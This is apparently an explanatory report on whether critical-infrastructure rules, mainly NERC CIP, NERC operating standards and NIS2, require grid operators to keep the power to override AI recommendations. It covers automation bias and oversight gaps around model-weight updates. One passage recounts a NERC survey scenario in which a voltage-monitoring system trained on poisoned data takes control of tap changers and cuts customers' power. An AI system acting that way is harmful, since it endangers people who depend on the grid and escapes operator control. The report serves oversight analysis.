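# Human override of AI recommendations in critical infrastructure: NERC CIP, NIS2 and the evidence on operator over-trust

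## How do control-room operators use AI recommendations, and what counts as an override?

Control-room operators work in shifts to monitor power grids, gas networks, water systems and railways around the clock, and step in when something goes wrong. They increasingly work with advice from AI, such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand, a shortened list of alarms or a proposal to switch a line. Human override is the operator's power to reject an automated recommendation, or to interrupt or reverse an automated action.

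People who ask whether infrastructure companies must preserve operators' power to override AI recommendations usually turn to two sets of rules. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) bind the companies that run North America's high-voltage grid. NIS2, a 2022 European Union directive on the security of network and information systems, covers energy, transport, water, health and other sectors.

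Neither NERC CIP nor NIS2 contains a general duty of human override for AI. Both are cybersecurity rules that cover who can access a company's computers, how the company protects them and what it does after an incident. A forecasting model can be secure against intruders and still be badly wrong about the evening peak. Any duty to keep a person in charge has to come from other rules, and the candidates are grid operating standards, EU electricity law and the EU's AI Act.

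### A shift in the control room

NERC calls the person on shift a "System Operator", but the industry also uses "system operator" for whole companies, such as the California Independent System Operator. Large control rooms divide the work. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) describe the control centre at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its staff include reliability engineers, meteorologists, generation dispatchers and shift supervisors.

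Control-room operators constantly have to match generation to consumption, or the grid's frequency drifts from its target of 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When weather forecasts are wrong or power plants change their output at short notice, operators have to buy or call up extra energy to cover any shortfall.

The control-room operator's other standing task is to keep lines and transformers within their limits, which relies on the energy management system (EMS), the software that gathers the grid's measurements. Sensors at substations send it power flows, voltages and the positions of circuit breakers every few seconds. Some readings are missing or wrong, so the EMS performs a *state estimation*, which searches for the set of voltages across the grid that best fits all the readings together. The standard method minimises the sum, over all readings, of (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ², where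 zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should show if the voltages were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. A faulty meter tends to produce a large difference between zᵢ and hᵢ(x), and the software can then discard its reading.

*Contingency analysis* starts from that estimate. The software removes one element, such as a line, from its model of the grid, recalculates the power flows and records any overloads, then restores the element and repeats the process for the next one. Engineers call a grid that would survive the loss of any single element "N-1 secure". Much of the control-room operator's work on overloads is therefore preventive, such as acting on a line that is fine now but would overload if its neighbour failed. If the estimated state is wrong, the contingency results are wrong too, and the operator may see nothing odd on the screen.

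Control-room operators receive alarms a few at a time on quiet days and in large numbers during storms. They issue a stream of instructions, some by telephone and some as remote commands, telling power plants to raise or lower production and substations to open or close breakers. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of a 2026 industry panel, Khuhro reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) summarizes the job as making sense of what is happening, deciding and acting. AI tools now exist for each of these steps, but far more of them help operators make sense of what is happening than help them act.

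### Where AI enters

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, which included a survey of 47 respondents. Load forecasting was the most advanced use and switching orders the least. The paper is now two years old and more tools have since gone into service, but that ranking still looks about right.

Control rooms routinely use AI for forecasting. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electric load, uses machine-learning models to predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The forecasts run two hours ahead in five-minute steps, a day ahead and a week ahead, and they update every hour. In Great Britain, the control room of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances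 the grid, uses a solar forecast that combines machine learning with live satellite images, according to The Energyst's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save 30m*. Older forecasts relied on weather models that update only every few hours, so they missed fast-moving cloud.

A forecast is a form of advice, though this is easy to forget because it proposes no action. Control-room operators use it to decide how much reserve to hold, and a wrong forecast can leave the grid with too little.

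Alarm triage, which means grouping alarms that share a cause and putting the important ones on top, is less mature. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes an example from NLR, the US national laboratory formerly called NREL. The system runs an AI model on the laboratory's own premises. It is funded by the Department of Energy and is still a research project.

AI is attractive for contingency screening because of its speed. ERCOT's calculation of the cheapest dispatch that would survive equipment failures takes so long that staff have to limit how many cases they study in real time. As of August 2025, ERCOT listed machine learning only as a possible way to cover more of them.

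Switching proposals have gone further than the 2024 survey suggests. NESO found that 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States had partly developed and operational tools for optimising the layout of the grid. Usually, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control-room operators. At TenneT, the Dutch grid company, the control room itself has such a tool, called GridOptions. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis written at the company, Koster (2025) describes GridOptions as one-directional because it gives context and recommendations but no way for the person to respond.

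Language-model assistants are the newest AI tools in control rooms. In 2025 the California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, began a pilot for handling requests to take equipment out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a plan for the assistant to flag anomalies in new requests, recommend next steps and answer typed questions, with its suggestions remaining advisory. It was in production by the time of the 2026 panel. The workload explains the interest. The ISO's reliability centre for much of the western US receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and Khuhro estimates that analysts need about 40 hours to review each day of outages. The tool now analyses the next day's 500 or so requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers keep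 final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

In April 2026, the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion, a control-room assistant. It runs entirely on the grid company's own computers and, according to VDE (2026), does not intervene in grid operations. ERCOT's 2025 review listed real-time advice from language models, including suggestions for emergencies, only as a potential use. PJM tried machine learning on a narrower task, identifying which outage tickets meant that new equipment was about to go live, but went back to human judgment because preparing the text took too much work.

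Nobody has a full count of the AI systems in use. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that outputs nobody can audit were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Without such a record, it is also hard to establish afterwards what a control-room operator was looking at when accepting or overriding the AI's advice.

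### One switching action, three modes

NERC's white paper describes three ways AI can work with a control-room operator: decision support, co-pilot and active control. They differ in how much of the action is already under way by the time the operator can reject it.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of GridOptions, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations and many new solar parks. Suppose, for example, that tomorrow's forecast is sunny and contingency analysis shows that one line would overload around midday if a nearby line failed. To prevent the overload, operators could open a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two sections of a substation, so that power from the solar parks takes a different route. This needs no new equipment and no payment to a power plant, but finding the right switch is hard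 because the number of possible combinations is very large.

The tool does its work on the evening before. It runs a fast, approximate flow calculation for every permitted layout at every time step, with and without equipment failures, and keeps the layouts that stay within limits for long stretches of the day. It then treats the day as a path from one layout to the next, where each step has a cost for switching and a cost for heavily loaded lines, and finds the cheapest path. Repeating this with different weights on the costs gives different plans. Some switch often and keep the lines lightly loaded, and others hardly switch at all. About 20 to 30 plans survive the selection. The simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations recalculates them accurately, and a dashboard shows them with the overloaded hours in yellow and red. All this may take an hour. (This first version searches and optimises.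 It does not learn from data, so it is AI only in a broad sense, but the control-room operator's position would be the same if a trained model had produced the list.)

In this form of *decision support*, the operator reads the table, picks a plan or none, and then carries out the switching by the ordinary procedure. Overriding the tool means choosing something other than what it recommends. Operators at TenneT prefer to leave all couplers closed when they can, and the table lists that default plan with the others. Operators can easily refuse a recommendation here, since nothing has happened yet and they have all evening. They may also know something the computation left out, which Viebahn and colleagues give as a reason for leaving the choice to them.

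The same action could instead come up at one o'clock the next day, when a *co-pilot* watching the live grid proposes opening the coupler immediately, gives its reasons and drafts the switching order. The control-room operator can accept, edit or reject the proposal. An override is now a response to one specific proposal, at a time set by the tool and probably while other things are going on. Nothing is switched unless the operator acts, as before. PJM's staff envisaged a similar arrangement for a method that would plan which customers to disconnect in an emergency. The tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues report that a control-room operator would still have to verify the plan before sending it to any grid owner.

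Under *active control* the system opens the coupler itself. It may first have to wait for the control-room operator's approval, which is what people usually mean by a human in the loop, and withholding that approval counts as an override. If the system does not wait, the operator can only interrupt the sequence or reverse it. Reversal is harder than it sounds because flows have shifted since the coupler opened, other equipment may have responded, and closing the coupler again is a new switching action that needs its own check.

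Active control already exists in grid operations, though for balancing energy rather than switching. The Swiss grid company Swissgrid brought its "Optimizer Autopilot" into production between January and May 2025. The tool calculates how much balancing energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner's company account, reports that the Optimizer began as decision support and that the control room hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Staff who had activated balancing energy for decades asked why a machine should do it better. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise the usage rate, then fully automated the step. Control-room operators now oversee the process and regularly check the results.

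So the people on shift had been overriding the tool wholesale by ignoring it, and the company responded by removing the step at which they could. That may well have been right, since the job was repetitive and had come to require more calculation than a person could do in the time available. But the project team's stated goal was the highest possible usage rate, and under that goal every refusal presumably counts as a failure.

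Override is harder to define for some kinds of AI advice. Overriding a forecast means substituting another number, or holding more reserve than the forecast implies. With alarm triage there may be nothing to override, because if the software puts the one alarm that mattered at the bottom of the list, the control-room operator has received no proposal to refuse. Override is therefore only part of *oversight*, which also includes monitoring an automated system and understanding its limits, so a person can have a working "reject" button and still have poor oversight.

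*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, without adequately checking other evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as opening the coupler on the tool's recommendation when the latest measurements already show that the forecast behind it has failed. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, such as when a control-room operator assumes the grid is normal because the alarm list shows no problems. A right to override directly addresses commission errors, but it does little about omission errors unless the operator has an independent reason to check.

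### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

NERC, a non-profit corporation, writes reliability standards for the bulk electric system (BES), the high-voltage North American grid and the generation connected to it. Most of the experts who draft the standards come from the industry. In the United States, a standard becomes binding only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it. FERC can send a draft back or order NERC to address a subject, but it does not write the text. NERC and its regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. Canadian provinces adopt and enforce the standards through their own arrangements. CIP is one family of NERC standards; others cover how companies operate the grid, train their staff and communicate.

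NERC also publishes a good deal of non-binding guidance. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026), a law firm's note on a May 2026 guideline, points out that the guideline is voluntary. The three modes in the white paper on AI are useful vocabulary but have no legal force. EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative, whose founding members include NERC and PJM, is also voluntary. It will produce a framework of failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails for AI in grid operations, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

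US states also regulate utilities. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission intends to judge those policies against accepted governance frameworks. So far it has only demanded information and has not set rules on who must approve what.

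The European Commission proposes the EU's main laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state must write it into national law and name the authorities that supervise and fine companies. Grid companies in neighbouring countries can therefore face somewhat different versions of it. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly, though national authorities also do most of its enforcement. The Commission sets detailed rules for running the electricity grid in further regulations, and national energy regulators oversee compliance.

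Of the companies above, the California ISO, ERCOT and PJM are subject to NERC's standards, and TenneT's Dutch control room is subject to EU law. Swissgrid, the only one that uses active control for a whole task, is subject to Swiss law instead.

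## Do the NERC CIP standards require a person to approve or override AI output?

The CIP standards do not require a person to approve or override an AI tool's output, though they do require people to approve many other things. For example, at a company like PJM or ERCOT, a senior manager has to approve the list of protected computer systems, and the company has to authorise each person's access to those systems and each change to their software. None of these approvals applies when a control-room operator accepts or rejects an AI tool's switching proposal.

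CIP still affects oversight indirectly, because it governs who can access an AI tool, who can change it and what the company records about it. How much of this applies depends on whether the tool counts as part of a BES Cyber System, a term defined with relays and control servers in mind.

### Which tools fall under CIP

The basic unit is the *BES Cyber Asset*. The current definition, which Certrec's *NERC Terminology Glossary* reproduces, covers a programmable device that, if "rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused", would harm grid equipment "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation". The reliable operation of the BES must also depend on that equipment. A BES Cyber System is one or more of these assets that a company groups because they perform a reliability task.

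The 15 minutes start when the device is needed or misbehaves, not when an intruder gets in. If someone corrupts a protective relay in March and a fault in July requires it to trip, the 15 minutes start at the fault. Under NERC's *CIP Definitions Final Draft* (2024), companies must also ignore redundancy in the affected equipment, so a transformer counts even if a spare stands next to it.

Many of these definitions are about to change. In March 2026 FERC issued Order No. 919, which approved 11 revised CIP standards, four new definitions and 18 revised ones. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), their main purpose is to let companies use virtualisation, in which one physical server runs several software-defined machines. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*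 (2026), and compliance with the new texts becomes compulsory in 2028. Companies may switch early, 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, so the first could have done so in late November 2026. Until 2028, neighbouring grid companies may therefore be working from different definitions.

The revision keeps the 15-minute test but capitalises "Reliable Operation" in the new definition of a BES Cyber Asset, which makes it a glossary term. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2024) explains that this ties the test to instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading failures. A company will find it easier to exclude an advisory tool whose bad advice could at worst cause a small local outage.

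After identifying its BES Cyber Systems, a company sorts them into high, medium and low impact under CIP-002. *Tech Talk with RF January 2026* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, gives CIP-002-5.1a as the version in use. High impact includes systems in control centres that coordinate reliability across a whole region and in the larger centres that balance generation and load. Medium impact includes systems that could knock out 1,500 megawatts at a single power plant, and systems at 500-kilovolt substations. All other BES Cyber Systems are low impact. In a separate order, FERC (2026) approved a later version, CIP-002-8, and a new definition of "control center".

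Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact and subject to fewer requirements, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). CIP-003 contains most of the rules for these systems, and its ninth version came into force on 1 April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). Order No. 918 approved a later version that will require companies to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Most of the requirements below therefore don't apply to an AI tool at a small wind farm, but all of them could apply to the same tool in PJM's control room.

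### Can advice meet the 15-minute test?

If someone corrupted an AI co-pilot, it could propose opening a busbar coupler when doing so would overload a line within minutes. The coupler would open only if the control-room operator accepted the proposal, so it is unclear whether such a tool is a BES Cyber Asset.

One can reasonably argue that an advisory AI tool is not a BES Cyber Asset. The definition covers devices whose failure "would" harm the grid, and a proposal that the operator rejects does no harm. The operator issues the command that opens the coupler, and operators train for years to recognise a bad one. If the tool fails, the operator still has the EMS and the written procedures, as before the company bought it.

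However, the definition does not exclude harm that reaches the grid through an operator's actions. Much of the EMS, such as alarm screens and contingency analysis, also only informs people, yet companies commonly protect these tools as BES Cyber Systems. The guidance attached to CIP-002 lists situational awareness among the services such systems provide. "Misused" also naturally describes a recommender that an intruder has set to produce harmful proposals. The redundancy rule might count against the company as well, since it could stop the company from relying on the EMS as a second opinion. But the rule covers only redundant facilities, systems and equipment, so it would not stop the company from relying on a sceptical operator.

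The case for including a live co-pilot seems stronger, mainly because of how companies already treat the EMS. The case is weak for a tool that plans switching the evening before, or for a day-ahead load forecast, because their output cannot affect the grid within 15 minutes. ERCOT's two-hour forecasts fall in between, because their first few values cover the next 15 minutes.

The company makes the initial classification and auditors review it. If human acceptance keeps a tool outside CIP, a company can cut its compliance costs by presenting the control-room operator as a safeguard, even if that operator never rejects anything. An auditor could ask how often and how quickly operators accept the tool's proposals, but a high acceptance rate may only mean that the tool is good. The share of wrong proposals that operators reject would be better evidence, though few companies are likely to have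 that figure.

### What CIP requires once a tool is covered

CIP-004 requires a company to confirm the identity of employees and vendor staff, check seven years of their criminal history and train them before they can use a high-impact system. The company must repeat the training at least every 15 months. These requirements help oversight by keeping unvetted people away from the AI tool. But the training covers security, such as handling passwords, escorting visitors and recognising an attack. An operator can complete it without learning how often the tool's recommendations are wrong or in what weather the errors occur.

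CIP-005 covers the electronic perimeter around the protected network. The company must have a reason for every connection it allows through the perimeter and must block the rest, and remote users need multi-factor authentication. The company must also be able to see when a vendor is connected remotely and cut the connection. Cutting the connection is perhaps the closest thing in CIP to overriding an AI tool, but it stops the vendor's access and leaves the tool's recommendations on the screen.

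*Records and monitoring.* CIP-007 covers the security of the machines themselves, including patches, malware, open ports, passwords and logs. The logs, which matter most for oversight, must record successful and failed logins and any malware the system detects, and the company normally keeps them for at least 90 days. They don't have to record what the tool recommended, what data it used or whether the operator agreed. A company could therefore comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct what its AI system had read and done, as Wilden's expert described.

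CIP-015, the newest of these standards, requires companies to monitor network traffic inside the perimeter and investigate anything unusual. Control centres have until 2028 to comply. This monitoring could reveal that a recommender had started contacting an unfamiliar server. It is much less likely to reveal bad advice, because bad advice reaches the same screen over the same connection as good advice.

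*Incidents.* CIP-008 requires a plan for responding to cyber security incidents, and companies report the qualifying ones to the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. An incident is a malicious act or suspicious event that compromises protected systems or tries to. If an operator follows a wrong AI recommendation and a line trips, CIP-008 doesn't apply unless there is some sign of tampering. NERC told FERC that it had received only one qualifying report in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026). The low count is good news about attacks if reporting is complete, but it doesn't measure bad AI advice.

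CIP-011 protects information that could help an attacker, such as network diagrams and lists of device addresses. It restricts what a company can safely put into an AI tool, and it applies wherever the information goes. It doesn't cover the tool's output unless that output contains sensitive details.

CIP-013 requires a plan for managing suppliers' security risks. When buying a covered system, the company must address issues including whether the vendor will disclose known vulnerabilities, report its own security incidents and provide a way to check that software is genuine. The company could also add contract terms requiring the vendor to publish error rates or give notice before retraining an AI model, but CIP-013 does not require those terms.

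One weakness is the data that feeds the tool. The *CIP Roadmap* (NERC, 2026), a January review of the standards, points out that CIP-012 protects communications only between control centres. Readings on their way from a substation to the control centre may cross a telephone company's network in old protocols that often lack encryption and integrity checks. State estimation would probably reject one false reading, but a consistent set of false readings could pass. The AI tool would then give advice that made sense only for a false picture of the grid, and the operator's other screens would show the same picture.

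### Can a model update slip past CIP-010?

A change to an AI tool ought to show up under CIP-010. The version now in force requires the company to record a *baseline* of five items for each high- or medium-impact system: the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source applications with their versions, custom software, network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise any change that departs from the baseline. The company must check beforehand which security controls the change might affect, and verify afterwards that they still work. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change before using it in production, and look for unauthorised baseline changes at least every 35 days.

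These requirements cover an ordinary software release. If the vendor replaces version 3.1 of a recommender with version 3.2, the version number in the baseline changes and the procedure starts. But the behaviour of a machine-learning tool depends largely on its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and a vendor can supply new weights for the same version 3.1. The operating system, applications, ports and patches all stay the same, so the procedure starts only if the weights are "custom software".

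A company could reasonably decide that they are, because weights determine what the tool does as much as its code does. A cautious auditor might insist on including them. But one could also argue that weights are data. Engineers regularly edit the EMS's model of the grid when a new line or power plant goes into service, which changes the results of contingency analysis without installing any software. By that analogy, a new file of weights is an update to a database. It is unclear from the five items which view is right, and an assessor could accept either.

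Other changes are harder still to fit into a baseline. Some models retrain automatically on recent measurements, perhaps every night. A language-model assistant may behave differently after someone edits its standing instructions or the documents it consults. A forecasting model can also get worse when nothing on the computer has changed, for example because a new data centre has altered the demand it was trained to predict.

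So, at least on a literal reading, a vendor's update can change what a tool recommends without changing the baseline. Even when the update changes the baseline, the required checks concern security. They confirm that the file came from the vendor and that passwords, ports and logging still work, so a new model that is worse at detecting overloads would pass.

Companies can close much of this gap voluntarily. They could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights as a baseline item, which would fit easily into CIP-010's existing procedure and reveal any replacement. They could also go well beyond that procedure by running each new model on a fixed set of past days before accepting it, and having experienced operators review every case where it disagrees with the old one.

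The next version, CIP-010-5, may help a little. NERC described it to FERC as moving change management "beyond a baseline-only configuration". But NERC made this change because virtual machines no longer sit on particular servers, which is a different problem from a retrained model on an unchanged machine.

### A switching recommender inside the control centre

Suppose a US grid company installs a tool like TenneT's GridOptions in a high-impact control centre and connects it to the EMS so that it can propose changes during the day. Even if the tool fails the 15-minute test, it is still a *Protected Cyber Asset* if it shares the protected network, because an intruder could use it to reach more important machines. Most of the same requirements on access, patches and change control then apply as for a device that passes the test.

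At one o'clock the recommender proposes opening the coupler, based on a solar forecast that went wrong an hour earlier. The proposal is wrong even though the software is genuine, every login is legitimate, the network traffic is normal and the company has complied fully with CIP. CIP doesn't require the tool to show the age of its forecast or explain its choice. It also doesn't require a reject button, though it allows one.

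If the company lets the tool open the coupler itself, the tool is a BES Cyber Asset on any reading, because it can affect the grid within seconds. The security requirements then apply, but they are much the same whether or not the tool waits for the operator's approval. CIP would not prevent a US company from removing that approval step, as Swissgrid did for balancing energy.

The company could instead put the recommender outside the perimeter and feed it a one-way copy of the EMS data. The recommender would then no longer be a Protected Cyber Asset. If the company also classed it as advisory, few CIP requirements would apply beyond those protecting sensitive grid information, even though the operator might see the same proposal on a nearby screen.

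Another part of Order No. 919 is relevant because some vendors will probably sell such tools as sealed appliances. Some requirements in the new standards apply only "per system capability", so a company that can show that a system cannot perform a required security action may use an equally effective measure instead. NERC gave the example of a "black box" device with few settings. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves these exceptions and nobody would know how many there were. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report each exception and send FERC an annual summary, although companies will not need approval in advance. The first summary is due in 2029, a year after compliance becomes compulsory.

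"Black box" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing about AI. CIP's exceptions are for equipment that cannot, for example, enforce a password rule. A company needs no exception for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, because CIP does not require the company to explain that reasoning.

### A cloud language model that only advises

The other case is an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers, has no connection to any equipment, and answers operators' questions, such as which procedure covers an alarm or which of tomorrow's outages overlap. The current standards fit such an assistant badly because they depend on a company being able to list its devices and document the state of each one. Alrich argues in *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?* that the standards' terms are no use in the cloud, because a customer can't track the devices on which a service runs. A vendor may move the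 model from one machine to another without anybody noticing.

In practice this keeps high- and medium-impact systems out of the public cloud. No rule explicitly bans hosting them there, but the company would struggle to produce the evidence that auditors expect. A cloud assistant is therefore workable only if it is not a BES Cyber System, meaning its failure would not harm the grid within 15 minutes. The company's best argument for this is that a person must approve the assistant's output before it affects the grid, although CIP itself doesn't require that approval.

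Few CIP requirements apply to an AI assistant outside the systems the standards cover. CIP-011 and the access rules in CIP-004 still apply if operators type protected information into it, and companies have been able to store such information in the cloud under those rules since 2024. The supplier plan in CIP-013 does not apply, because it covers only purchases of high- and medium-impact systems and some associated equipment. CIP also does not require a record of the assistant's baseline configuration, or require the vendor to tell the company when it replaces the model. Operators might therefore take advice from a model that behaves quite differently from the one the company tested.

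This wouldn't matter much if operators used the assistant only to look things up. But if they came to rely on it during disturbances, the claim that it cannot affect the grid within 15 minutes would gradually become untrue. CIP-002 requires companies to review their classifications at least every 15 months, but a company would notice this change only if the review looked at how operators actually use the assistant.

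Order No. 919 doesn't resolve any of this. GE Vernova, which makes grid equipment and software, asked FERC to address cloud deployment in the order, and FERC replied that the subject was out of scope. NERC is working on cloud deployment in a separate project, through proposals known as the "100-series". Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes these as a parallel and more flexible model for cloud and third-party systems. An informal comment period ran until 21 August 2026, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a July presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026).

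The drafters have proposed a new term, BCSS, for cloud services that would count as protected systems. Alrich approves of keeping the 15-minute test but objects that the definition also depends on two undefined terms, "cyber service" and "system". He doubts that NERC or FERC will approve the 100-series unless this changes. The series would allow a protected AI system to run in the cloud, but because it keeps the 15-minute test, companies can still argue that an AI assistant is not a protected system unless the drafters settle whether advice can cause harm within 15 minutes.

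### What the CIP Roadmap has to say about AI

The *CIP Roadmap* was a chance for NERC to decide whether AI needed new standards, since its task was to compare the existing standards with emerging risks, including AI. NERC first surveyed the industry on 34 risks, and "Targeting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools and Capabilities" ranked 18th. NERC then narrowed the list to 22 risks and scored them itself with help from its regional bodies. In the final ranking, AI came 21st, ahead only of "regulatory lag".

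NERC rated each risk from one to five for likelihood and for impact, then lowered the overall score to account for existing protections. Attacks on AI tools got 2.25 for likelihood and 3.33 for impact, for an overall score of 4.5. Supply-chain attacks, the top-ranked risk, got 4 and 4.67, for an overall score of 10.3. So NERC thought an attack on AI tools could do real damage but was unlikely.

The ranking deserves only modest weight. The survey had 88 responses, and Buchanan reports that 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks and that the results were close together. NERC cautions that its scores are better read as high, medium or low than as exact positions. New risks also tend to score lower, because one part of the likelihood score is historical precedent, and a risk with no known precedent gets the lowest mark on that part. AI tools have not been in control rooms long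 enough to have much of a record.

More importantly for override, the survey's only item on AI was about attacks in which someone deliberately poisons a model's training data. In its example, a sabotaged autonomous system for monitoring voltage takes direct control of *tap changers*, the devices that adjust a transformer's voltage, and moves them back and forth until customers lose power. The survey had no item for an operator accepting bad advice from a model that nobody had tampered with. The low rank for poisoned training data is therefore no evidence that the risk from bad advice is small.

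When NERC matched risks to possible new controls, the only control it listed for AI was better incident response playbooks. Its main recommendations covered other measures, such as multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems and encryption on public networks. NERC also raised the cloud project from medium to high priority. This change may affect AI more than anything else in the Roadmap, because it names AI as one of the main areas in which cloud systems for the grid are growing.

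Work on all three had started by July 2026, but none of them would make CIP cover the control-room operator's decision. Voluntary guidance from US and allied cybersecurity agencies recommends human oversight of AI in industrial control systems. The control-room operator's authority to act comes from NERC's operating and personnel standards, which are separate from CIP.

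## Which other North American grid rules give the operator the final decision?

NERC's operating and personnel standards come closer than CIP to giving the control-room operator the final decision. They require a certified person on shift and oblige power plants and other companies to follow that person's instructions. But they do not require a person to approve AI recommendations or state a right to reject them. Operators can reject AI advice because nothing in the standards obliges anyone to follow it.

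The standards apply to companies by role. A "Reliability Coordinator" oversees a whole region, and a "Balancing Authority" matches generation to demand. A "Transmission Operator", despite the name, is a company that runs lines and substations. PJM holds all three roles.

| Standard | Version | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-001 | TOP-001-6 | Grid companies act to keep the grid reliable, and others follow their instructions |
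| IRO-001 | IRO-001-4 | The same, for regional coordinators |
| PER-003 | PER-003-2 | Certified people fill the real-time operating positions |
| PER-005 | PER-005-2 | Companies train operators for a defined list of tasks |
| PER-006 | PER-006-1 | Power plant staff learn how automatic protection affects their units |
| COM-002 | COM-002-4 | People confirm spoken instructions |
| TOP-010, IRO-018 | TOP-010-1(i), IRO-018-1(i) | Companies judge the quality of real-time data and analysis |
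| PRC-006 | PRC-006-5 | Relays disconnect customers when frequency falls too far |
| PRC-012 | PRC-012-2 | Companies review automatic remedial schemes |

TOP-001-6 is the most recent of these. IESO's *Standards Roadmap Milestone* (2026) gives 1 April 2024 as its enforcement date in Ontario, the same as in the United States. Canadian dates often differ from US dates. New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* lists the same three PER versions with local start dates between 2017 and 2021. The other texts in the table took effect in the United States between 2016 and 2021, before companies began selling language-model assistants to control rooms.

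### Do the definitions presuppose a human being?

NERC's glossary defines a System Operator as "an individual at a Control Center" of one of these companies who operates or directs the operation of the bulk electric system in real time. In ordinary English, an "individual" is a person, and PER-003 supports that reading because it requires the individual to hold a certificate that NERC issues to people who pass its examination.

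The definition depends on another glossary term, "Control Center", which currently means a facility "hosting operating personnel". Read literally, that wording excludes a building that runs part of the grid with no staff. According to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), NERC revised the term to clear up confusion between "control" and "authority". A company that owns transmission lines will have a control center if it can operate equipment remotely at two or more locations, even if another company has the authority to decide what happens there. The revision covers more companies but does not change the word "individual".

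An Operating Instruction is "a command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state of some part of the grid. The glossary adds that a discussion of options is not a command. An AI recommendation is therefore not an Operating Instruction, because it is a proposal and comes from software. If the control-room operator accepts the AI's proposal and telephones the substation, the operator's call is the Operating Instruction and the proposal has no legal effect.

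TOP-001 is less clear about orders that a tool sends directly to a power plant. An order that nobody in the control room saw is hard to describe as a command by personnel, so on a literal reading the plant has no duty under TOP-001 to obey it. One could argue instead that the operators on shift are responsible for the tool, so its orders are theirs, much as a manager is responsible for an automatic email. Under either reading, the plant's contract with the grid company or the market rules probably require it to follow electronic dispatch signals.

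### The duty to act and the duty to obey

TOP-001 requires a grid company to maintain reliability "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions", a phrase that goes back to NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3*. Only issuing Operating Instructions requires a person, because the company can take its "own actions" through a person, a relay or a computer program.

Until 2017, PER-001 required companies to give their operating personnel the responsibility and authority to take real-time action. NERC retired it when the current duty to act took effect. A company whose operators had no power to act would still struggle to comply with TOP-001, but the explicit requirement to give them that authority is gone.

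TOP-001 still contains a narrower grant, requiring companies to give their System Operators authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. If an AI tool is part of a company's assessment system, the control-room operator can refuse to let a vendor take it down for an update during a storm. This power over AI covers only the timing of the work, and the operator has no say in whether the new model is any good.

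Power plants, distribution companies and balancing authorities must comply with a Transmission Operator's instructions unless the action "cannot be physically implemented" or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A recipient that cannot comply must tell the Transmission Operator. The drafters' notes in NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* (2015) explain that the physical exception exists because a Transmission Operator may ask for something impossible if it doesn't know enough about the recipient's system.

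The exceptions do not cover disagreement with an instruction. Suppose an AI tool wrongly recommends cutting a plant's output by 300 megawatts, and the control-room operator issues the instruction. The plant's staff may be sure that the forecast behind it is wrong, and they can tell the operator so. But if the operator insists and the cut is safe and lawful, they have to make it. The control-room operator is therefore usually the last person who can refuse the AI's advice on its merits.

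IRO-001 puts regional coordinators at the top of this chain, with the same exceptions. An operator at a transmission company may ignore the company's own AI tool, but the company must comply if the regional coordinator's operator accepts similar AI advice and issues it as an Operating Instruction. When one company asks another for emergency help, NERC's *TOP-001-6* repeats the exceptions and adds that the requesting company must already have used its own comparable emergency procedures.

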